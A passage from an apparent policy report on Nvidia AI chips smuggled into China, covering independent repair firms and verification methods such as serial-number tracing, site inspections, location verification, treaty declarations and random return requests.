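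For 2025, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips arrived, but it grows as the chips age. With the same constant failure rates and no further arrivals, between 26 and 71 per cent of those chips would still work at the end of 2028 without repair, compared with 76 to 93 per cent if workshops repaired four in five failures. An estimate of China's smuggled computing power made that year will therefore depend heavily on how well repair firms can fix failed chips by then.

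## What Nvidia and server makers can see after a sale

Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers know how many chips they have sold and usually who bought them first. After that, they rely mostly on the owner for information, and an owner who sends chips to China has a strong reason to mislead them. They can check customers before a sale, visit data centres afterwards, examine warranty returns and collect software reports from running chips. When chips are repaired independently, the companies lose much of the information they could have got from warranty returns, and owners can more easily refuse to share software reports.

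### Serial numbers and the Gigabyte rack

The maker can look up a serial number to see where it shipped a unit, but it often can't trace the unit past the next sale or two. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), customers buy the chips from Nvidia, server makers, or resellers. Most resellers are small firms around the world that get their stock from a few large distributors. Nvidia may never learn the name of a reseller's customer.

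US law gives sellers only a limited reason to find out where their chips end up. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions if an order has warning signs, and they are not allowed to deliberately avoid learning the answers. But if an order from Malaysia looks ordinary, they seem to have no duty to check where the servers are a year later.

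According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's records show how much has been shipped to each recipient over time, but not what is in a building today. BIS requires inventory logs only from data centres in one special authorisation programme.

A serial number is most useful once someone has found the chip. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, was in a Shanghai data centre. The site had links to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

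The reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) connects the data centre to a $14 million loan. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise money. Much of that equipment was listed at the same site. A lender has to be able to identify a server it accepts as security, so the loan paperwork linked serial numbers to a Chinese address, which Gigabyte's sales records could not do.

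Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a licensed sample. The company said the rack should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how the rack got there. Gigabyte's trace makes it unlikely that the serial numbers were a mistake, but nobody has established how the rack reached China. A line in a loan file is also weaker evidence than a sighting, because a dishonest borrower could list equipment it does not have.

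Gigabyte had required its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. It said it would stop supplying the Malaysian customer if the customer had broken the agreement, and that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. It also believed it had sent the customer small shipments after the rack. So for about a year, Gigabyte's records showed the rack in Malaysia, and they probably still would without the reporters.

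### Customer checks

Exporters are supposed to establish who the customer is before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald write that most do little more than collect documents to confirm that the buyer is not a shell company or a front for a restricted one. These checks can catch a company with no staff and no data centre. They are much weaker against a real cloud company that runs some of its chips and passes on the rest, and they are no help once the chips have shipped.

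Megaspeed had real data centres. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (no relation to Alice Huang), told two congressional committees on 1 December 2026 that he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations". He could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on it, how many chips Nvidia had sold it or why the sales stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority published this summary, which is critical of him, instead of a transcript.

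The next day the committees questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Jensen Huang had said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), another Republican summary, includes two relevant points.

Teter said he had ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, but that Nvidia may not have told the server makers about its blocks on companies in Alice Huang's network. If it did not, a customer Nvidia had rejected could have ordered the same chips from a server maker unaware of the block. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte subsidiary. It is unclear which suppliers were still shipping after the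 October block. Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips is a tiny share of what a large cloud company owns, and honest owners do lose track of equipment. But 50 B200s were worth about $2.6 million in China at July 2025 prices, and 100 customers who each lost 50 would lose 5,000 in total. Anyone who ignored losses of up to 50 chips would miss many of the small deals that reporters have found.

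Neoclouds are cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants to know who a neocloud's customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the rules. A customer list would help Nvidia notice an operator that has far more chips than its customers need, as long as the list is accurate.

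### Counting the chips at Megaspeed

Nvidia visits sites after shipment, which can test whether the documents are accurate. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites.

That leaves 50,000 GPUs, or 37 per cent of the imports, outside Nvidia's count. Nobody has proved that they went to China. Some could have been in warehouses, on their way to a data centre, or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. The import figure may also run to a later date than the count.

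Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. Jensen Huang told the House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, citing a risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof of diversion.

A count reveals a gap only if someone compares it with everything the customer bought. Megaspeed apparently bought from both Nvidia and Aivres, a server maker, so neither seller would automatically have known the total. Records reviewed by Reuters suggest its purchasing was even more complicated. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*, reports $13.3 billion in hardware deals, including an $804 million order from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The records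 also include $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of Alibaba. The $13.3 billion counts deals rather than deliveries, so it cannot be compared directly with the $4.6 billion of imports.

An inspector with a complete list of serial numbers could ask to see ten chips chosen at random instead of counting them all. If 37 per cent of the listed chips were missing, a gap as large as Megaspeed's, the chance of all ten being present would be 0.63 to the tenth power, or about 1 per cent. The hard parts are getting the list and verifying that the ten objects shown are the chips requested.

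### Replica servers in the Supermicro indictment

A 2026 US indictment illustrates the risk of relying on labels during inspections. Prosecutors charged three men connected with Supermicro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged conspirators set up non-working replicas after the real servers had left for China, and put the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on them. One defendant allegedly attended an inspection posing as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

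These are allegations, and the defendants are the three men, not Supermicro. The indictment says that about $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary it calls Company-1. According to Epoch AI, the only servers that the indictment explicitly says reached China were $510 million worth in April and May 2025. The indictment also says that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use most of what it ordered. A visitor who knew the size of the orders might have noticed this without checking serial numbers.

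BIS became suspicious and placed a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made the allegations public. Other sellers and the public learned about the scheme only from the indictment.

Inspectors could address this by testing equipment as well as looking at it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that they check the identity of everyone who shows them around, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the servers work. The strongest test, which a replica cannot pass, is to switch on a chip and verify its identity cryptographically. This takes more time and expertise, and BIS has little of either to spare, so it would probably have to test selectively or rely on private auditors.

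Visits may also have other purposes. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker, known as William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted, so the visit apparently did not stop the deal.

### Warranty returns that never happen

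The maker learns from a warranty return which chip has failed and who wants a replacement. The owner starts the process, so a return takes no extra effort from the maker, unlike an inspection.

When an independent firm repairs a chip, the maker learns nothing. The two Shenzhen firms can repair up to 8,400 chips a year, perhaps half or more of them H100s. If the owners had gone to Nvidia or a server maker instead, those companies would have received the chips' serial numbers from inside China.

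That comparison exaggerates how much information makers lose to repair, because few owners of smuggled chips would have shown the maker a serial number. Without the workshops, most would have scrapped the chip, kept it for parts or tried to have the original buyer make the claim. A claim by the original buyer would have left a misleading trace. Repair mainly removes the temptation to risk such a claim, which is strongest for the most valuable chips. The owner of a dead H200 worth $105,000 might try one through an intermediary if nobody in Shenzhen could fix the chip.

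A lack of returns could also be informative. Operators of the Delta supercomputer replaced 0.45 per cent of their chips a year. At that rate, a customer running 10,000 chips should need about 45 replacements a year, and one running 1,000 should need four or five. If faults occur independently, the chance of needing none in a year is about 1 per cent with 1,000 chips and negligible with 10,000. A large customer that never reports a dead chip is either unusually lucky, getting repairs elsewhere, or holding fewer chips than it bought.

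This check would expose a front company that had sent everything to China. It would work much less well on a company that kept most of its chips. At Delta's rate, 136,000 chips would need about 610 replacements a year and 86,000 would need about 390. But Delta's rate is uncertain and could be from 0.2 to 1 per cent, so 136,000 chips might need 270 to 1,360 replacements a year and 86,000 might need 170 to 860. Because these ranges overlap, a vendor could not tell which number of chips a company had without much better failure data, which Nvidia and the server makers may well have. There is no public sign that any of them uses returns this way.

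A lack of contact from the owner stops being a useful signal once the warranty expires, because lawful owners of old A100s then also have a good reason to stop contacting the maker.

Repair can also make serial numbers less reliable. If a workshop moves a working H100 processor package to a board from another module, the label on the board may lead to the wrong sale. How often this happens is unknown, but it would complicate any attempt to trace old chips from photographs or loan records.

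### Nvidia's changing position on smuggling

For years Nvidia publicly doubted that smuggling was a serious problem. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic, which wanted tighter export controls, cited customs cases in which smugglers had packed graphics cards with live lobsters and hidden processors under a false pregnancy belly. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* recounts that Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales", although customs authorities had released photographs and documents. That year Jensen Huang also said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

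Jensen Huang changed his position in December 2026. In the closed interview on 1 December, he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the Republican summary. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic member, gave a similar account. Two days later, Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee and told its chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

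He conceded much less about Nvidia's conduct. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that Nvidia was still investigating.

His testimony settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't help estimate how much, because he referred to reports by others and gave no figure from Nvidia's records. US officials had already pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, as Dent (2026) reported in October in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

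Senators also asked about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, which he had not disclosed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The relationship matters because customer checks depend on people being willing to question a large customer. Teter raised a suspicion about it with the House committees, saying that one "must consider the possibility" that his chief executive had wanted him to raise Megaspeed with the US government as a favour to Alice Huang.

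### How location verification works

Sales records and inspections describe a chip at only one moment. Location verification is meant to provide regular updates while the chip is running. The chip would send signed replies to trusted servers, and the time those replies take would be used to estimate its location.

The first is the signed reply. Each recent Nvidia chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature, which the landmark checks against the matching public key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. A correct signature shows that this particular chip replied.

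Next comes the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometres

away. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 kilometres, which fits a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal somehow travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.

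A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy or the cable may take a long route. The method can show that a chip is near a landmark but cannot directly show that it is in China. Using several landmarks narrows the area. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

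The last part is a registry of which chips exist and where each should be. Without one, a checker who learns that a chip is near Singapore cannot tell whether that is a problem. More importantly, no one will notice that a chip has not responded unless they were expecting a response.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, which is trivial for Nvidia. They report that a basic version already works on H100s. They acknowledge that a determined owner with enough control over the network could distort the timing, and that the landmarks need protection. A dense network of landmarks near likely smuggling routes would make the timing harder to distort. Even an imperfect method would be useful, because a smuggler who must defeat it has more work to do and more chances to make a mistake.

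### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia introduced its own version, Fleet Intelligence, as optional software in 2025. It checks whether chips are where they should be by combining reports from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results in a BIS audit.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, but gave no starting date. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all of them were B300s, at about 2.5 H100e each, they would make up only about 1 per cent of global AI computing power. That share is based on Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips, at 660,000 H100e, made up about 3 per cent of the global total at the end of 2025, which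 implies a total of about 22 million H100e.

The new rule targets the right kind of customer, since Megaspeed was a cloud company outside the United States, but it leaves out other buyers, such as universities, telecoms companies and ordinary businesses. It is unclear whether the rule would have applied to the Malaysian customer that received Gigabyte's rack. Even if it had, the software could not have reported the rack's journey to Shanghai, because chips send no data while they are packed in a crate. Nvidia would have seen only that the rack had never started reporting or had stopped, and someone would have had to ask why.

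### Chips that location checks may not reach

Location checks work best on new chips whose owners want to follow export rules. The chips in Chinese repair shops are mostly older, and many of their owners would have good reason to refuse the checks.

| Chips | Able to sign a reply | Likely reach of location checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100s in China | Probably not | None |
| Smuggled H100s | Yes, in a prototype | Only if the holder cooperates |
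| Licensed H200s in China | Probably, as a close relative of the H100 | Only if a licence or contract requires it |
| Smuggled B200s and B300s | Yes | Only if the holder cooperates |
| New Blackwell chips at neoclouds outside the US | Yes | Good, once they are running |

The first obstacle is the age of the chips. Nvidia's location feature was reportedly due to appear first on Blackwell chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could extend it to the Hopper generation. The A100 is more doubtful because Nvidia introduced the security features that let a GPU prove its identity to an outside checker later, with the H100. Those features rely on a secret key put in the chip at the factory, which an update cannot add.

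Even a chip with the right hardware needs the reporting software and a connection to the landmarks. The owner of a smuggled H100 can leave out the software. A company can also train or run a model on servers with no link to the public internet, as some do for ordinary security reasons. Nothing in the H100 makes it stop working if it never contacts Nvidia.

If Nvidia had a full registry of H100s and asked every owner to report, it could in theory use the missing reports to identify chips that may have been diverted. But the list would also include chips that had failed, were in storage or belonged to honest owners who did not want to install anything. It would show who first bought each chip but not where the chip is now, and the first buyer of a chip sold in 2023 and resold twice since may no longer exist.

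Independent repair makes it easier for owners to refuse location checks, though it does not defeat the checks technically. Warranty service is one of the few things Nvidia could withhold from owners who refuse. It could try to require location reports in exchange for that service, so that an owner who stopped reporting would lose the right to replacements. That would be a strong incentive for a company with no other way to fix its chips, but a much weaker one where a workshop can repair many of the same faults for $1,400 to $2,800. It would have no effect on owners who never had a warranty.

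### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of checking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip bills the Senate might include in the annual defence bill, which almost always becomes law.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for that purpose on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by then. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said after the interview with Jensen Huang that Nvidia's chief executive had softened his opposition to laws against smuggling.

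The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must be one that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department may choose among several mechanisms, including location signals, inspections and statements by companies.

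This leaves the Act's effect very uncertain. Gigabyte already had written assurances from its customers, and its rack still ended up in Shanghai. Statements alone would add little, although the department might decide that they don't count as reliable verification. Rehman also objects that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. The Supermicro allegations support that criticism, since staging replicas takes preparation.

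The chip industry doubts that the tougher option is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill and works on its technical side, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Fleet Intelligence supports his account, because Nvidia cannot easily argue that the basic method is infeasible when it already checks the locations of 100,000 GPUs.

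The Act would do little about chips that are already in China. It covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the requirement takes effect. A resale in Shenzhen might legally count as such a transfer, but resellers there are unlikely to install an American tracking mechanism before selling.

### Beijing's objections

In July 2026, when senators moved to add the three measures to the defence bill, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

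The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had raised a more specific concern a year earlier, on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

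Location verification can work without a back door. The landmark only needs to record that a certain chip answered and how long it took, without access to the owner's data or the ability to switch the chip off. Nvidia could publish the software for others to examine. Chinese officials would still have reason to worry, because the owner would be running code from an American company subject to American law, and an update could add functions later. Inspecting the software would not show what the firmware and hardware can do.

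The objection matters most for licensed chips. Owners of smuggled chips would refuse to report their location whatever Beijing thought, but a company such as Tencent might accept location checks as a condition of buying H200s if its own government allowed it. Beijing already requires its approval for each purchase, so it can block any sale that comes with a tracking condition. Blocking those sales would shift more Chinese demand to domestic chips or to smuggled ones, whose location would not be reported.

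## What repair firms could tell the inspectors of an agreement

If states agreed to declare their AI chips, inspectors would probably check the first declarations against the makers' sales records. Those records list smuggled chips in the wrong country, and repair prolongs the error by keeping the chips working. Independent repair firms handle chips after they are smuggled, so what the firms know could help inspectors correct the records, but getting the firms, their customers and the Chinese government to share it would be difficult.

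### A first declaration checked against sales records

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry to which chipmakers would report their production and sales. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs documents and purchase data from large users.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with draft articles for a treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s within 120 days, giving the chips' location, type and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days, and authorities would check it against several years of sales records and other sources.

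Suppose Nvidia's records list 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, but smugglers have moved 2,000 of them to China. If China declares only the chips that the records list in China, its declaration matches the records but is 2,000 chips short. If it also declares the smuggled chips, its total is 2,000 higher than the records show, and inspectors have to work out where the extra chips came from. Only serial numbers can match the extra chips in China to the ones missing from Malaysia.

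Even an honest declaration by the Chinese government could miss a large share of the country's computing power, because the government may not know where many smuggled chips are. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald that they made up between a tenth and a half of the country's capacity for training AI models.

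Without repair, the error would shrink as the missing chips failed. But if workshops fix four in five failures, the survival model estimates that 76 to 93 per cent of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would still work three years later. These chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's total, since inspectors could track new ones from the factory. According to the draft agreement, this offers little reassurance because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. By its figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit for a single training run in about 12 days. Those 1,000 chips are roughly 0.2 per cent of the number in Epoch AI's median estimate, though someone would have to bring them together and connect them.

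Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. An early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites that national intelligence agencies had identified. Baker found no known major failures of the strongest version.

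Inspectors of AI chips would also need information from outside the declarations. The draft agreement suggests monitoring the black market for chips, including the repair sector.

### Advertisements, parts and test rooms

Advertisements are the easiest trace of repair firms to find, and inspectors can use them to learn a firm's location, the chip models it accepts and its prices. They are poor evidence of how many chips a firm repairs or how well it repairs them. Ensei's offer to replace HBM stacks, for example, is doubtful.

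Inspectors could learn little from most parts purchases, because gaming-card repairers buy the same transistors and capacitors. Some equipment is more specific to AI chips. A workshop needs a matching baseboard to test H100 modules and a stencil cut to the package's solder pattern to reball them. Anyone buying dead H100 modules by the dozen is probably repairing them or selling them to someone who does.

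A test room is harder to hide because of the electricity it can use. The larger Shenzhen firm's room has space for 256 servers, which could hold 2,048 H100s at eight per server. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts. The electricity supplier would notice that load, though satellites would probably miss a site of that size.

Inspectors could not safely ignore a test room just because it belongs to a repair firm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips stacked on a table are plainly not running. The same is true of chips on a repair bench, but a full test room is physically a small data centre. Under the draft agreement, more than 16 H100s in one place count as a cluster, so both Shenzhen firms would probably have to declare their premises.

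The most valuable information repair firms could provide is the serial numbers of the hardware they repair. The larger firm could see up to 500 serial numbers a month, and a workshop that guarantees its repairs already has reason to record them. Inspectors would also want the processor's built-in identifier, since a repairer may have moved the processor to another board.

### What Chinese purchase records reveal

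Chinese public institutions publish records of some of their purchases of restricted chips. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes CNN's finding that at least six universities on a US blacklist have reported such purchases in recent years. Two of them, both known for military ties, did so within the past few months.

Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. According to *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September, and Beihang University bought four A800s in April, two and a half years after lawful sales of that model ended.

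The purchases Baptista itemises total 20 chips and C4ADS counted 56, so the two reviews found at most 76. Epoch AI estimates that about 6,000 times as many were smuggled, and some of the 76 may have entered China lawfully. None of the purchases Baptista itemises is big enough on its own to require registration under the draft agreement.

The records are more useful for finding suppliers. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its H200s from a little-known company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, and C4ADS found that regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. The notices contain little information about where the chips came from, but inspectors with the right to question a reseller could ask for its invoices and the chips' serial numbers.

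Universities also rent chips. In January, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. Rented chips never appear in the university's purchase records, and the contracts give little indication of where the servers are. The servers' owners are likely customers for repair firms because they can't rent out broken chips.

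Maintenance terms could connect purchases to repairs. A university that buys an H100 in China cannot count on Nvidia's warranty, so it has good reason to ask the reseller for one. A reseller that promises three years of cover must keep spares or have an arrangement with a workshop. C4ADS's brief lists hardware and stated purposes but no maintenance terms. Full tender documents are the best place to look, because they usually contain more detail than the notice announcing the winner. Searching them for warranty periods, response times and named service companies would take little effort and no one's cooperation.

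### A hypothetical count from two lists

Serial numbers from repair firms could also help estimate the number of smuggled chips through capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch of fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. For chips, inspectors would compare the serial numbers from repair firms with those from known diversion cases.

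The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose inspectors record 2,000 serial numbers of smuggled chips in repair firms. Investigators separately have 5,000 serial numbers of chips that smugglers took to China, and 40 chips are on both lists. So 2 per cent of the chips in repair firms come from known cases. If the repair firms see a fair sample of all smuggled chips, the known cases must also cover about 2 per cent of the total, which is

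*N* = 2,000 × 5,000 / 40 = 250,000 chips

Unlike estimating the number of chips from repair volumes, this method doesn't require the failure rate or the share of broken chips that reach independent firms, the two figures that made the earlier estimate so uncertain.

Chance alone could easily make the overlap ten higher or lower than the expected 40, so the estimate of the total would still be imprecise. If the matches occur independently, a 95 per cent interval for the total runs from roughly 180,000 to 350,000 chips.

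The matches may not be independent, because one owner could send several chips from the same diverted server to the same workshop. If the 40 matches came from five complete servers of eight chips each, there would be only five independent events, and the interval would widen to about 110,000 to 770,000.

The lists also have to cover the same kind of chip. A lawfully bought A100 can turn up at a repair firm but never in a diversion case. If half of the 2,000 repaired chips were lawful, the correct estimate would be 125,000. Restricting the count to H100s would remove most of this error. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If altered labels or transplanted packages hid ten matches, the real overlap would be 50 and the correct estimate would be 200,000.

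### Why the two lists may not be independent

The calculation assumes that chips from known diversion cases are as likely to reach a repair firm as other smuggled chips. If they are *k* times as likely, the true total is *k* times the estimate. In the example, *k* = 2 would mean 500,000 chips and *k* = 0.5 would mean 125,000.

The estimate could be too low or too high. An H100 smuggled in 2023 has had more time to break than one smuggled in 2025, and investigators have had more time to trace it. Older chips would therefore appear on both lists too often, making the estimate too low. But the biggest known cases involve thousands of chips, which may have gone to large companies with their own engineers, while repair firms probably see more chips from small owners. Recent cases also include many Blackwell chips, which the workshops may not yet be able to fix. Both factors would reduce the overlap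 between the lists and make the estimate too high.

Inspectors could reduce the problem by making separate estimates for each model and year of sale. A third list would help more, and loan documents could supply one. These documents, such as those that revealed the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai, sometimes contain serial numbers, and a chip doesn't have to break to appear in them. If the three possible pairs of lists gave very different totals, the lists in at least one pair could not be independent.

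No one has published either list, so the count is only a proposal and provides no evidence about the number of chips. American prosecutors and server makers could probably assemble the diversion list now, but compiling the repair list would require access to the workshops.

### Registering firms and reporting serial numbers

The simplest policy would be for China to require AI chip repair businesses to register and keep a log, as pawnbrokers in many countries must. The log would record each chip's serial number, processor identifier, fault and outcome. Only around a dozen such firms are known, so the administrative burden would be small. The logs would also give inspectors failure and repair rates, which nobody has for China.

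Reporting the serial numbers to inspectors is more sensitive, because the United States could use them to find smugglers and punish their customers. But the capture-recapture estimate needs only the number of matches between the two lists. A trusted body, or software that both sides had checked, could compare the lists and release that number without naming any owner. Correcting the baseline would require more disclosure, because inspectors would need to know which chips had moved and where they were.

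The draft agreement's rules would need adjusting for repair. They treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, which is sensible because workshops can revive so many. But they require 14 days' notice and approval before a chip moves. A firm receiving 500 chips a month would generate hundreds of applications, and its customers would face long delays and be tempted to skip the procedure. Standing approval for trips to a registered workshop, with chips logged at both ends, would be more practical.

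### An amnesty for undeclared chips

Owners will not report smuggled chips if they would lose the chips or be punished. An amnesty would let them register the chips by a deadline without penalty. The United States would have to take part, because its ban on using or servicing smuggled chips would otherwise still apply. BIS's May 2026 guidance for "bona fide operators" of data centres is a limited precedent.

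Access to official repair would give owners a strong incentive to register their chips. Workshops cannot fix a chip with a failed processor or failed HBM without donor parts, but Nvidia could supply a complete replacement package. An owner who declared an H200 would have a much better chance of keeping it running.

The draft agreement also suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. At current Chinese prices this could be expensive, because governments would have to outbid workshops that want the chips for repair or parts.

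An amnesty rewards people who bought smuggled chips, and the prospect of one could encourage more smuggling. Limiting the amnesty to chips the maker shipped before negotiations became public would reduce that incentive. The maker's records reliably show the shipping date even when they are wrong about where the chip is now.

### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to test whether chips are at their recorded locations. BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a central registry and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

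If 1 per cent of registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked owners to produce about 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. They could also estimate the total missing. If a registry listed 500,000 H100s in South-East Asia and owners failed to produce 30 of the 300, around 10 per cent, or 50,000 chips, would be unaccounted for. Some might have been scrapped or lost, but this would still be a far better measurement than any published estimate of smuggling.

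The method is most useful in the countries from which chips disappear. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Requesting a chip there could show that it had left its registered owner, but not that it was in Shenzhen. Inspectors in China could request only the chips that China had declared, so the method would not find undeclared chips there.

An honest owner might be unable to produce a chip because it is in a repair workshop. A repair log dated before the inspectors' request would confirm that. A dishonest owner might put the requested serial number on another chip, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, and workshops that move packages between boards have the skills to make the swap convincing. Inspectors could detect a working H100 with the wrong identity by requesting a signed reply from it. A dead chip cannot produce one, so an owner who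 returns a dead chip should have to meet a higher standard of proof.

A smuggler with a good courier might also meet the deadline by getting one chip back within 48 hours, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require established shipping companies, which makes this harder, and repeated requests would make it expensive.

On-site visits are the main alternative to return requests. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, and would cost about $2.5 million a year. Inspectors could visit large sites and send return requests to small ones.

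### Repair information in the six layers

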